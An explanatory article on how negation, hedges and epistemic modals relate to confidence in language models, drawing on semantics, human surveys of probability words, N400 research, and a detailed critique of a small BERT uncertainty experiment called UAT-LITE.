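# Do language models track negation, hedges and modal verbs the way people do?

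## What do negation, hedges and modal verbs say, and what is a model's confidence?

The word "not" denies a claim, while "probably" and "perhaps" weaken it. Modal verbs relate a claim to the evidence: "might" means that the evidence leaves the claim open, and "must" means that the evidence settles it. A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and people now use these models to summarise, check and answer questions about documents that often contain these words. To find out whether models respond to the words as people do, researchers need to work out what the words mean and how to measure a model's confidence. They measure confidence in several ways, and the results can disagree.

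Take a doctor's note that reads "The patient is stable", and change it one word at a time.

### Negation and contradiction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Negation* (2015) describes negation, at its logical core, as an operator that switches a statement between true and false. "The patient is not stable" is true exactly when "The patient is stable" is false. Negating a statement doesn't make it less certain. A doctor who has just watched a patient's blood pressure collapse can be certain that the patient is not stable. Someone who gives a 95% probability to "The patient is stable" should give 5% to "The patient is not stable", since the two have to add up to 100% (the rule of complementarity). If the doctor adds "not" to the note, a reader who trusts it should give the 95% to "The patient is not stable" instead of moving towards 50%.

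"Not stable" is less informative than "stable", because it leaves open whether the patient is getting worse, close to death or dead. Logicians call two statements contradictories if exactly one of them must be true, and contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false. "The patient is stable" and "The patient is dead" are contraries, because both are false if the patient is alive but getting worse. People often give a negated sentence a stronger meaning than its literal one. Taken literally, "I don't think the patient is stable" says only that the doctor lacks the belief that the patient is stable, but listeners usually take it to mean that the doctor believes the patient is not stable. A test based on strict logic alone may therefore mark a model down for interpreting a sentence the way people ordinarily do.

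A contradiction joins a claim to its own negation, as in "The patient is stable and the patient is not stable." Exactly one of the two halves is true (*Contradiction*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), so the whole sentence is false whatever the patient's condition. A reader can therefore be certain that it is false without learning anything about the patient. With vague words such as "bald" or "tall", however, people often accept that somebody is neither bald nor not bald, and some accept that somebody is both. "Stable" is also vague, and a charitable reader may take the sentence to mean that the patient is stable in one respect, such as breathing, but not in another. Aristotle's version of the law of non-contradiction allows for that, since it excludes only opposites that hold at the same time and in the same respect.

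### Hedges, "might" and "must"

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "epistemic markers" for words such as "certain", "might" and "maybe". The term covers any word or phrase that shows how sure a speaker is or how the speaker knows something. Strengtheners such as "I am sure that" raise the speaker's commitment to a claim, and hedges lower it. "The patient is probably stable" makes the same claim as "The patient is stable", but with less certainty. How much less depends on the hedge. "Probably" expresses more certainty than "possibly", so a reader who treats them alike misses part of their meaning, even if people differ over the exact percentages.

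People hedge to be polite as well as to express doubt. Research reviewed by Ulmer and colleagues found that speakers do this more with people of higher status and when the consequences are serious. A junior doctor who tells a consultant that the patient "might be stable" may be fairly confident.

An epistemic modal is a modal verb that expresses what is possible or certain given what is known. In "The patient must rest", "must" expresses a requirement, so it is not epistemic there. Linguists have two main accounts of what epistemic modals mean.

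One account comes from *What 'must' and 'can' must and can mean* (Kratzer, 1977), which defines "must" through logical consequence and "can" through compatibility, each relative to a background. For epistemic uses, the background is a body of knowledge or evidence, such as the readings on a patient's monitor. "The patient might be stable" is true if the patient is stable in at least one of the possibilities compatible with those readings, and "The patient must be stable" is true if the patient is stable in all of them. Kratzer later added an ordering, so that "must" covers only the most normal possibilities and a far-fetched one does not count against it. The account doesn't use numbers, and one open possibility is enough for "might", whether it is remote or quite likely.

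The other account uses probability thresholds. Lassiter (2010), in *Gradable epistemic modals, probability, and scale structure*, placed "possible", "probable", "likely" and "certain" on a single scale of numerical probability. Yalcin (2007), in *Epistemic Modals*, proposed that a statement with "probably" is true when the probability exceeds one half. He treated "might" as meaning that something holds in some possibilities, and "must" as meaning that it holds in all of them. Lassiter gave these verbs probability thresholds too. As Holliday and Icard (2013) summarise his view in *Measure semantics and qualitative semantics for epistemic modals*, a "might" statement is true when the probability is above some value θ, and a "must" statement is true when it is at least 1 − θ. If θ were 5%, "The patient might be stable" would be true if the probability of the patient being stable were 6% and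 false if it were 4%, while "The patient must be stable" would be true only at 95% or above.

One version of Kratzer's account allows a bad inference, which is part of the case for using probabilities instead. It ranks possibilities, and it counts A as at least as likely as B if, for every possibility in which B holds, some possibility in which A holds ranks at least as high. If staying stable is at least as likely as getting worse, and also at least as likely as dying, this ranking implies that staying stable is at least as likely as getting worse or dying. That is wrong when the chances are 40%, 30% and 30%, because the chance of getting worse or dying is then 60%. Probabilities block the inference, but Holliday and Icard built orderings without numbers that block it too. The argument is therefore evidence against one way of ranking possibilities, and does not show that the meaning of these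 words has to contain probabilities.

Researchers disagree about whether "must" makes a weaker claim than the plain statement. Von Fintel and Gillies (2021), in *Still going strong*, argue that "must" entails the plain claim and sounds weaker only because it signals indirect evidence. For example, someone who sees people come in with wet coats might say "It must be raining", while someone watching the rain would say "It is raining". Lassiter answered with examples from real texts, including a car advertisement whose writer says the mileage "must be 138,000, but I don't know for sure". Von Fintel and Gillies reply that the writer starts considering more possibilities halfway through the sentence. The question seems open enough that a model isn't clearly wrong if it gives "must be stable" 95%, slightly less than it gives the plain note.

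Modals also produce a subtler contradiction. "The patient is stable and might not be stable" sounds wrong, and Yalcin noticed that sentences of this form still sound wrong when one merely supposes them. "Suppose the patient is stable and I do not know it" makes sense, but "Suppose the patient is stable and might not be" is hard to understand. Yet "might not be stable" cannot simply be incompatible with "is stable", because it would then entail "is not stable", which is absurd. Yalcin therefore treats "might" as a condition on a body of information. Information that settles that the patient is stable cannot also leave open that the patient is not.

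### How a model produces probabilities

BERT-type classifiers, which sort texts under fixed labels, and current chat models are both transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each into a list of numbers. Layer after layer then updates each list with information from other tokens, which is how a nearby "not" or "might" can affect the result. From the final numbers the network computes a score for every possible output: each label in the case of a classifier, each token in the vocabulary in the case of a chat model. A function named softmax converts the scores z into probabilities that add up to 1:

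p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a model reads "The patient is probably stable" and must answer "yes", "unclear" or "no" when asked whether the patient is stable. If it gives those answers scores of 2, 1 and 0, the scores convert to probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%.

It is not obvious what such a percentage measures. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that a model trained only on text learns only to match how texts continue. It may give "stable" a high probability because doctors often write that word. On this argument, none of the model's internal states is a belief, because truth is not the standard they have to meet. Hofweber and colleagues argue that further training that rewards truthful answers can change this, and they propose using a model's next-token probabilities to measure how strongly it believes something. Researchers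 can use these probabilities as a measurement without settling whether models have beliefs, but they have to specify which output each probability belongs to.

### The readouts of confidence

The simplest readout is the top output probability, the share that goes to the likeliest answer. In the example it is 66.5%.

Entropy takes in the whole distribution and measures how spread out it is:

H = −Σ_i p_i log₂ p_i

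For probabilities of 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, the three terms are about 0.39, 0.50 and 0.31, which add up to an entropy of about 1.20 bits. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. With three answers, it peaks at 1.58 bits, when each has a third. Two distributions can have the same top probability but different entropies. For example, a 60/40/0 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits, and a 60/20/20 split has 1.37 bits.

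Top probability and entropy don't show which answer a model favors. A model that gives 95% to "true" and one that gives 95% to "false" have the same top probability and the same entropy, 0.29 bits. To find out which way a model leans, researchers ask it whether a statement is true and measure the probability it gives to "true". Negating the statement should change that probability but leave the entropy the same.

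A chat model can also express its confidence in the text it generates, either as a number ("I am 80% sure") or through its wording ("The patient is probably stable"). Neither need match the model's underlying probabilities. Some companies do not release those probabilities, so researchers have to ask the same question many times and count the answers. Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did this with yes/no questions, asking each up to 20 times. For OpenAI's models, whose probabilities they could check, the counts closely matched the probabilities.

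Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. In a calibrated model, for example, 45% of the answers given with 45% confidence are right. Calibration describes a set of answers, so no single answer can be calibrated or uncalibrated. A calibrated model can still be of little use. If half of all patients are stable, a model that answers 50% for every patient is calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones are stable. Each readout of a model's confidence needs its own check. Ulmer and colleagues examined the uncertainty that five commercial models expressed in their answers and found calibration errors of up to 44%. The models' use of strengtheners and hedges ranged from a perfect match with correctness to a negative correlation, in which more confident wording went with wrong answers.

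### Whose uncertainty?

"How uncertain is the model about this sentence?" can mean three different things.

A question about confidence can be about the speaker, such as how sure a doctor sounds, and a reader can answer it from the text. Yalcin distinguishes expressing a degree of confidence from reporting one. A doctor who writes "The patient is probably stable" expresses fairly high confidence in a sentence about the patient, whereas one who writes "I am 70% confident" reports their own state of mind.

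A model's confidence can mean the probability it assigns to the claim itself, such as the claim that a patient is stable. The doctor's words are evidence for that claim, along with all the other information available to the model. If the doctor writes "probably stable" but the chart shows a failing heart, the model's probability should drop below any value that "probably" suggests. Conversely, reading "Paris is possibly the capital of France" should not lower the model's probability that Paris is the capital.

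A model's confidence can also mean how strongly it favours one reply over the others. A model given a doctor's note that says "The patient might be stable" and asked whether the writer expresses doubt can rightly put 99% on "yes", with an entropy of 0.08 bits. Asked whether the patient is in fact stable, the same model might rightly give 50% to "true", with an entropy of 1 bit. The two results are consistent because the note clearly expresses the doctor's doubt but leaves open whether the patient is stable.

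So if a classifier's entropy does not rise on hedged sentences, whether that is an error depends on what its labels mean. If the labels are "certain" and "doubtful", a clear hedge should change the label but leave the classifier as confident as before. If they are "the patient is stable" and "the patient is not stable", confidence should fall.

The table gives the correct responses for a model that trusts the doctor and has no other information about the patient. Any number the model states should agree with the second column.

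| The patient... | Probability given to "true" for "The patient is stable" | Entropy over "true" and "false" | Faithful wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| is stable | near 100% | low | "is stable" |
| is not stable | near 0% | as low as for the plain note | "is not stable" |
| is probably stable | above 50%, below the plain note | higher | a hedge of similar strength |
| might be stable | above 0%, usually well below the plain note | usually high | "might" or an equivalent |
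| must be stable | equal to the plain note or slightly lower | low | a sign that the doctor inferred it |
| is stable and is not stable | unchanged from before the note | unchanged from before the note | a mention of the conflict |

On these true-or-false questions, the top output probability falls as entropy rises, so it is high for the plain and negated notes and lower for "probably". If the question is whether the contradictory note is true, the right answer is "false", with near certainty. The "might" row is the least precise. On Kratzer's account, "might" requires only that the possibility be open, so a doctor who is certain that the patient is stable would still be literally correct to write that the patient "might" be stable. Readers infer doubt because a doctor who knew more would normally have written more, so how far the probability should fall depends on how people use the word.

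## How do people understand "not", "might" and "probably"?

Since at least 1967, psychologists have studied how people understand hedges by asking them to put a percentage on words such as "likely" and "possible". They have studied "not", which doesn't stand for a percentage, by measuring how readers respond to negated sentences and what those sentences bring to mind.

### Probability words

*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) collects the average probabilities that people gave to 52 expressions across 20 studies. The respondents were mainly students, physicians, other medical workers and science writers. Mosteller and Youtz ran the survey of science writers, and 238 of the 637 they approached replied, according to the archived data set, *Numerical Meanings of Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 2006). Although the studies differed in their questions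 and respondents, the averages for most expressions varied only modestly between them. "Certain" averaged 95% and "impossible" 1%.

*The Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities* (Vogel, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2022) pooled 21 studies from 1967 to 2018 and averaged the probabilities people gave to the 35 expressions that at least four studies covered. The averages run from 7% for "impossible" to 95% for "definite", with "perhaps" at 50%, and are spaced fairly evenly. But for 29 of the 35 expressions, the studies differed by more than chance would explain. Eleven of the studies used students, and only one asked patients, who have to make sense of such words in a doctor's letter.

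Kucharski's *CAPphrase* (2026) is a much larger data set, from an online quiz in which more than 5,000 people gave a percentage for each of 19 phrases. Thimons's *Tidy Tuesday* (2026) uses it to compute most of the figures in the table below. The figures for "probably" and "probably not" come from the University of Illinois' *Perception of Probability Words*, a 2019 survey of 123 people, mostly undergraduates. Those for "possible" come from Spedden and Ryan's *Probabilistic Connotations of Carcinogen Hazard Classifications* (1992), which surveyed 76 graduate students.

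| Word or phrase | Median answer | Spread of answers | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| almost certain | 95% | middle 80%: 90–99% | Thimons |
| likely | 75% | middle 80%: 60–85% | Thimons |
| probable | 75% | middle 80%: 60–85% | Thimons |
| probably | 70% | middle 50%: 60–75% | University of Illinois |
| possible | 50% | standard deviation: 22–27 points | Spedden and Ryan |
| might happen | 40% | middle 80%: 15–60% | Thimons |
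| probably not | 25% | middle 50%: 15–30% | University of Illinois |
| unlikely | 20% | middle 80%: 5–30% | Thimons |
| improbable | 10% | middle 80%: 1–30% | Thimons |
| almost no chance | 2% | middle 80%: 1–10% | Thimons |

The people who took Kucharski's quiz were volunteers, mostly native English speakers, and Thimons notes that they were highly educated. Members of the general public may well disagree with one another more than they did.

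People agree more on the order of these words than on the numbers they assign to them. Research that Vogel and colleagues reviewed suggests that each person uses the words consistently but that people differ from one another. In one of those studies, British, Greek and Malaysian respondents ranked 23 expressions in much the same order but gave them quite different numbers.

On average, people put "might happen", "could happen" and "may happen" at between 39% and 42%, though their answers vary widely. Kucharski reports in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* that people split almost evenly when the quiz asked whether "could happen" or "might happen" conveyed the higher probability. An average of 40% is far higher than Kratzer's account of "might" requires, but it doesn't refute the account, because people who put a number on the word are guessing what the speaker had in mind.

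### Why "possible" splits readers

Mosteller and Youtz singled out "possible" as an exception because it meant different things to different people. Spedden and Ryan list the nine studies in Mosteller and Youtz's collection that covered the word. The studies' averages range from 27% to 55%, and the science writers' average was 33%. For "probable", the averages in ten studies ranged only from 62% to 80%.

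Later papers disagree about the overall figure for "possible". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, give Mosteller and Youtz's value as about 37%, while Ulmer and colleagues, who also draw on one further study, give 42%. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), which pools several sources, uses 46%. Weighting may explain part of the difference. The plain mean of the nine original averages is 42%, but weighting each study by its number of respondents lowers it to 36%, because the two largest studies gave low values.

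None of these averages describes what most people think. Spedden and Ryan told their students that scientists had classified a chemical as a "possible human carcinogen", and asked them to rate it from 0 (definitely does not cause cancer) to 100 (definitely does). The mean was 43, but only three of the 76 students gave an answer between 31 and 49. About a third chose 50, the most common answer. Petridis and colleagues describe answers in the earlier research as split between those near zero and those near 50%. A natural explanation is that some readers take "possible" to mean "we can't rule it out" and others take it to mean "it could go either way".

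So a model that always puts "possible" at 43% would match the human average almost perfectly, yet hardly any person would agree with it.

### How context changes the numbers

People take the same word to mean a higher probability when it describes a common event. Ulmer and colleagues credit this finding, the base-rate effect, to 1986 research by Thomas Wallsten and colleagues. If a leaflet says a headache is "likely" after taking one drug and a stroke is "likely" after taking another, readers will tend to assign the headache a higher probability, because headaches are more common.

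Letting the base rate affect how you interpret a hedge is a mistake if the question is how sure the writer sounds, but not if the question is whether the patient will have a stroke. Many surveys don't make clear which question respondents should answer, so a base-rate effect in people or models isn't an error by itself.

The severity of an outcome also affects how people interpret these words. In research that Ulmer and colleagues describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, even though the two conditions were equally common. One possible explanation is that speakers tend to soften bad news to be polite, and listeners correct for it.

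The order of the questions can also change the answer. Spedden and Ryan's students put "probable" at 60% on average when they rated it first, but at 70% when they had already rated "possible". Each group had only 38 students, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain. The average for "possible" was 43% in either order.

People also round their answers, 86% of which ended in 0 or 5 in the University of Illinois survey. A gap of two or three points between a model's answer and the human average therefore means little, because hardly anyone distinguishes 72% from 75% when turning a word like "probably" into a percentage.

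### Why "likely" and "unlikely" do not add up to 100

People place "unlikely" further from 50% than "likely", so the two values add up to less than 100. They add up to 85 in the human figures that Petridis and colleagues took from Mosteller and Youtz, where "probable" and "improbable" add up to 84. In the quiz data, the sums are about 92 and 85. *Empirical Scaling of Common Verbal Phrases Associated with Numerical Probabilities* (Lichtenstein and Newman, 1967) had already reported that 188 people put "quite likely" at 79% and "quite unlikely" at 11%, a sum of 90. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz) found that, except in phrases with "chance", positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts.

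Mosteller and Youtz proposed that adding "very", "not" or "un-" to an expression halves its distance from the end of the scale. If "likely" means 70%, which is 30 points below 100, then "very likely" should mean 85%, which is 15 points below 100, and "unlikely" should mean 15%, which is 15 points above 0.

The rule fits the newer quiz data fairly well. It predicts 86.3% for "highly likely" from the average of 72.6% for "likely", and people gave 85.3%. It predicts 14.3% for "improbable" from the average of 71.4% for "probable", and people gave 13.4%. It does worse on "unlikely", predicting 13.7% when people gave 19.0%.

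These sums don't show that people reason badly about probability. A fair coin is neither likely nor unlikely to land heads, so the two words are contraries, and their probabilities don't have to add up to 100%. "Probably" and "probably not" come closer to testing whether people follow that rule for a claim and its negation, because "probably not" means that the negation is probable. Their medians in the University of Illinois survey are 70% and 25%, which add up to 95%. Most people answered in steps of five, so that is about as close to 100% as the sum could get without matching it exactly.

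Negative wording may also make people's answers less precise. In *Never Say "Not"* (2012), Michael Smithson and colleagues reanalysed how people had interpreted sentences from a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. People's estimates varied more for negatively worded terms such as "very unlikely" than for positive ones such as "very likely". Petridis and colleagues note that this loss of precision is separate from any shift in the average estimate, and that a later survey of a larger and more general sample also found it.

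The quiz data show at most a weak version of the effect for words on their own. The standard deviation is 11.3 points for "unlikely" and 10.3 for "likely", but it is slightly lower for "improbable" (11.6) than for "probable" (12.0). "Highly unlikely" has a larger spread than "highly likely", but some of the difference may come from people misreading the phrase. Kucharski removes extreme answers from his analysis for this reason, whereas Thimons's figures include them.

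A percentage also leaves out part of what these words convey. Teigen (2023) points out that "possible" and "not certain" can express similar expectations while directing attention to opposite outcomes. A surgeon who calls recovery "possible" draws attention to recovery, while one who calls it "not certain" draws attention to the chance that it won't happen.

### How readers process "not"

About 400 milliseconds after a person reads a word, electrodes on the scalp pick up a negative wave, called the N400, in the brain's electrical activity. It is larger when the word fits poorly with what came before.

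In *Brain Potentials Related to Stages of Sentence Verification* (1983), Ira Fischler and colleagues recorded the N400 while people judged whether simple sentences were true, such as "A robin is a bird", "A robin is a tree", "A robin is not a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". The N400 was larger for "tree" than for "bird" whether or not the sentence contained "not", even though "A robin is not a tree" is true and "A robin is not a bird" is false. This early response followed the association between "robin" and the last word rather than the truth of the sentence. People could still go on to judge the sentences correctly.

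This result may mean that people first understand the sentence without "not" and then apply the negation. Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg suspected that the result was partly due to the odd sentences. People normally deny something only if somebody might have believed it, and nobody believes that a robin is a tree.

*When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle* (Nieuwland and Kuperberg, 2008) compared negated sentences that people might naturally say with ones they would not. A natural sentence began "In moderation, drinking red wine isn't" and continued with "bad" or "good". An unnatural one began "A baby bunny's fur isn't very" and continued with "hard" or "soft". In the natural sentences, the N400 was larger for the word that made the sentence false, as it was in sentences without negation. In the unnatural ones, it was about the same for both words.

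The second experiment greatly weakens the case that every "not" causes a delay. It also affects how researchers should compare people with models, because people's own first response to bare sentences like those about robins and trees doesn't reflect the negation. A model's next-token probability is the closer counterpart of the N400, since both depend on how well a word fits the words before it. When a model answers "Is this sentence true?", researchers should compare its answer with people's final judgements, which are much more accurate than their first response.

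Readers also need to represent what a negated sentence implies is true. In *"I Am Not Guilty" vs "I Am Innocent"* (2004), Ruth Mayo and colleagues gave people descriptions of a person, some negated, followed by a sentence about something the person did. Participants decided whether the behaviour fitted the description. Some traits had a ready opposite, such as "messy" for "tidy", while others, such as "adventurous", did not.

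When people read that somebody was not tidy, they were quicker to recognise behaviour that fitted a messy person. They seemed to have replaced "not tidy" with "messy". When a trait had no ready opposite, they were instead quicker to recognise behaviour that fitted the denied trait. Mayo and colleagues concluded that people in this case keep the original idea and mentally tag it as false.

On that account, a reader can turn "The patient is not stable" into "The patient is unstable", but "The patient is not diabetic" has no such replacement, so the reader has to think of diabetes and remember that the doctor denied it. A model that associates the second sentence with diabetes is doing something that people do too, and it makes a mistake only if it then answers that the patient has diabetes.

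### What "the way humans do" can mean

A researcher who says that a model handles these words as people do may be making any of four claims. The first is that the model matches the human average. This is the easiest to test, but the average differs between studies. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) used Vogel and colleagues' results to assign "likely" to probabilities between 55% and 70%, while at least half the people in Kucharski's quiz put it at 75% or higher. The same model could therefore pass a test based on one set of results and fail a test based on the other.

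A model can also match the spread of answers across a group of people, for instance by sometimes assigning "possible" a probability of 10% and sometimes 50%. But a single person tends to use such words consistently, so this variation would make the model a worse imitation of any one reader.

A third aim is to match human errors. This suits a researcher who wants to use a model to study how people read, but it is a poor aim for a model that summarises medical notes. A model of human reading should at first fail to register "not" in the robin sentences, but should register it in the one about wine.

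The last option is to follow logic, where "not" reverses a claim and the probabilities of a claim and its negation add up to 100%. People aren't always this consistent. Some people who took Kucharski's quiz chose one phrase as the more probable of a pair but later gave it the lower number, and some reversed their choice when they saw the same pair again. In Spedden and Ryan's survey, 11 of the 76 students rated "probable" no higher than "possible".

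A model that reads documents for someone should follow logic when it interprets "not", because there is a right answer. It should rank hedges by likelihood as most people do and give them roughly the same probabilities, though this still leaves a wide range of acceptable answers for "possible".

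## Does a text classifier become less sure when a sentence is negated, hedged or contradictory?

The claim that models react to strong markers of uncertainty but not to graded ones comes from a small experiment with BERT, which Google released in 2018. In *UAT-LITE*, Hossain, Roy Dipta and colleagues (2026) gave a modified BERT 15 inputs and recorded its top output probability for each. That probability was 85% for "might" but 99% for both "probably" and "possibly". They concluded that the model responds mainly to "strong lexical uncertainty markers rather than gradated epistemic cues", but later softened this wording in a revised version.

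The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion, mainly because the model's confidence varied more between inputs without a hedge. A larger test in the same paper also gave a different result for negation.

### How the modified classifier works

Dropout is a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal numbers to zero, so that the network doesn't depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn it off after training, and the same text then always produces the same output. If they leave it on, the output varies from run to run. In 2016, Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed using this variation to measure uncertainty. Their reasoning was that if the answer changes when different numbers are set to zero, the training data didn't determine it.

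UAT-LITE runs BERT on the same sentence several times, usually five or ten, with dropout on. It drops 10% of the numbers that represent the tokens at the start, 20% in the attention layers and 30% in the feed-forward layers that alternate with them. To measure how unstable token j is, it takes the standard deviation of each of the token's d starting numbers across the runs, then averages them:

U_j = (1/d) Σ_k SD(z_jk)

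It uses these values to change attention, the step in which tokens take in information from one another. BERT computes a score a_ij for how much token i should take from token j, and a softmax turns the scores into shares. UAT-LITE shrinks the scores first:

ã_ij = a_ij · e^(−λu_ij)

Here λ is 0.5 and u_ij is an instability value. If u_ij is 0.4, a score of 2 falls to about 1.64. Each run uses the instability measured in the runs before it. UAT-LITE then averages the label scores from all the runs and converts the averages into probabilities.

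By default, Hossain and colleagues set u_ij to the instability of token i, which shrinks all of token i's scores by the same factor. An unstable token therefore spreads its own attention more evenly, but its instability doesn't reduce the attention it receives. They describe this as giving unstable tokens less weight, which would be roughly right if u_ij were the instability of token j.

The instability value also can't measure how a hedge changes a claim. UAT-LITE computes it before BERT has combined a token with its neighbours, so "might" should get much the same value in every sentence, and any effect of its meaning has to come from the rest of the network. The values are noisy. Multiplying every token's starting numbers by the same constant shouldn't change how the tokens rank by instability, but when Hossain and colleagues tried it, the correlation between the old and new rankings was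 only 0.10 to 0.23, where 1 would mean they were identical.

### The 15 inputs

The table gives the confidence of ordinary BERT and of UAT-LITE on each input.

| What the input tests | Cue | Plain BERT | UAT-LITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "excellent" | 53% | 100% |
| | "not excellent" | 52% | 100% |
| | "not stable" | 55% | 100% |
| Hedges | "definitely" | 51% | 100% |
| | "probably" | 53% | 99% |
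| | "possibly" | 52% | 99% |
| | "might" | 51% | 85% |
| Contradiction | "healthy, stable" | 52% | 99% |
| | "healthy" and "dying" | 53% | 90% |
| Ambiguous words | "bank account" | 51% | 70% |
| | "bank closed" | 55% | 99% |
| | "bat" | 54% | 83% |
| Syntax | simple | 55% | 82% |
| | medium | 53% | 54% |
| | complex | 53% | 83% |

The hedge results mean little, because confidence varied even more among inputs without hedges. The classifier was 82% confident about a simple sentence included to test syntax, which is lower than the 85% for "might", and 54% confident about a sentence of medium complexity. Its confidence was 70% for "bank account", in which the meaning of "bank" is clear, and 99% for "bank closed", which Hossain and colleagues chose because it is ambiguous. Since two inputs without hedges can differ by 45 points, the 14-point gap between "possibly" and "might" could come from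 other differences between the sentences. Each figure is for one representative input and one random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), so there is no way to estimate how much of the gap is due to chance.

A test could separate the effect of a hedge from the effect of the sentence around it by putting each hedge into hundreds of sentences and comparing the classifier's output for each with its output for the same sentence unhedged. The test would also need a control word that adds no doubt, such as "currently", because any extra word can change the output. And it would need people's judgements of the same sentences, which Hossain and colleagues did not collect.

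Even if the gap is real, it doesn't follow the degree of certainty that the words express. In surveys, people put "might" and "possible" fairly close together and "probably" well above both. A classifier that tracked degrees of certainty would therefore separate "probably" from "possibly" and keep "possibly" close to "might". UAT-LITE instead kept "probably" close to "possibly" and separated "possibly" from "might". Since "might" expresses at most slightly more doubt than "possibly", the classifier would seem to be reacting to the form of the word. One difference in form is that "might be stable" replaces the verb in "is stable", whereas "is possibly stable" keeps it.

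### The plain model's confidence

Plain BERT's confidence stayed between 51% and 55% on every input, including "excellent", which is barely above chance when there are two labels. Another test in the paper shows that a properly trained BERT doesn't normally behave this way. On 500 sentences from film reviews, plain BERT identified the sentiment correctly 92% of the time, with an expected calibration error of 6.2 points. This measure groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. The model's average confidence must therefore have been within 6.2 points of its accuracy, or at least 85.8%.

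UAT-LITE's jump to 100% is just as odd. With two labels, a confidence of 53% corresponds to a gap of 0.12 between the two label scores, and a confidence that rounds to 100% needs a gap of at least 5.3. UAT-LITE uses the same trained weights as plain BERT, so dropout and slightly flatter attention seem unlikely to make the gap more than 40 times larger.

The most likely explanation is a fault in the plain model, such as an untrained final layer in this test. Other figures in the paper also suggest uneven training. On SQuAD 2.0, where the model decides whether a passage answers a question, UAT-LITE's accuracy is about 71% in one analysis and about 50% in two others. Whatever the cause, a model that starts at 51% confidence has almost no room to become less confident, so the plain BERT column can't be used to tell whether ordinary classifiers respond to hedges.

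### What dropout measures

Hossain and colleagues also list an "epistemic uncertainty" for each input. In machine learning, that term means uncertainty from the model's limited training and is unrelated to epistemic modals. "Aleatoric" uncertainty would remain however much training data the model had, because the text itself leaves the answer open. *UAT-LITE*'s figures don't separate the two, since the uncertainty in all 15 rows is 100% minus the confidence.

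Dropout can separate them if researchers look at how much the runs disagree. The usual measure is mutual information, which is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual runs:

I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ_m H(p_m)

If two runs each give 50% to "stable", the average is 50%, the entropy is 1 bit for each run and for the average, and the mutual information is 0. If one run gives 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50%, but each run has an entropy of only 0.47 bits. The mutual information is then 0.53 bits, and the uncertainty comes from the model only in this second case.

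The model's own uncertainty is usually a small part of the total. *Exploring Predictive Uncertainty and Calibration in NLP* (2022) compared several methods of estimating uncertainty, including a version of BERT that treats its weights as uncertain, and found that the uncertainty in the data was generally larger. A worked example with a Finnish sentence in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) shows the same pattern.

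Disagreement between runs would be the wrong test of whether a classifier handles hedges correctly. A classifier that has seen thousands of notes saying that a patient "might be stable" can learn that such notes leave the patient's condition open. Every run should then give about the same middling probability, so the correct response would have high entropy and mutual information close to zero.

### Is unchanged confidence under "not" an error?

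UAT-LITE was 100% confident on both "excellent" and "not excellent". Hossain and colleagues call the model "negation-invariant" and suggest that it may be insensitive to the reversal of meaning. But they don't report what the labels were or which one the model gave, so its confidence doesn't show whether it ignored "not". The label could have changed correctly from "positive" to "negative", or it could have stayed "positive", which would be a confident mistake. The same is true of "not stable", for which they call the high confidence desirable.

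Vasilakes, Zerva and colleagues point out in *Learning Disentangled Representations of Negation and Uncertainty* that linguistic theory treats negation and uncertainty as independent parts of meaning. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a classifier to become less confident when a sentence is negated.

Sentiment is a special case because something "not excellent" can still be good. In *The Effect of Negators, Modals, and Degree Adverbs on Sentiment Composition*, Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017) measured how people rate such phrases. They showed people four terms at a time, asked which was the most positive and which the most negative, and turned the choices into scores from −1 to 1. Negating a positive word lowered its score by 0.926 on average, so a word that scored 0.8 would typically fall to about −0.13, which is close to neutral, rather than to −0.8. If UAT-LITE's task was to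 tell positive from negative sentences, a model that judged these phrases as people do would therefore probably have been less sure about "not excellent" than about "excellent".

Modal verbs had about a third of the effect, lowering the scores of positive words by 0.317 on average. The score fell noticeably for 231 of the 258 phrases with modals. People find modal phrases less positive, so a sentiment classifier whose confidence falls a little on "might" could be detecting that difference without representing how likely anything is.

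The contradiction result has a similar problem. Confidence was 99% for "healthy, stable" and 90% for "healthy" with "dying", which Hossain and colleagues take as a sign that the model detected the inconsistency. But "healthy" is evidence of positive sentiment and "dying" of negative sentiment, just as "superb" and "awful" are in the consistent sentence "The food was superb and the service was awful". Without such a sentence for comparison, we can't attribute the nine-point difference to the contradiction. It is also smaller than several differences between the inputs that contain neither a hedge nor a contradiction.

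### The larger negation test

Hossain and colleagues also tested negation on 200 examples from MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs. The classifier labels each pair according to whether the first sentence (the premise) entails the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The team put "It is not true that" in front of each hypothesis and measured how the classifier's output changed.

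Plain BERT's confidence fell by 8.3 points on average and its entropy rose by 0.152. The gap between its two most likely labels narrowed by 14.2 points. UAT-LITE changed almost as much, with confidence falling by 8.0 points and entropy rising by 0.139. Hossain and colleagues suggest that the smaller change shows a more controlled response, but a 0.35-point difference in confidence on 200 examples and one seed is weak evidence for that.

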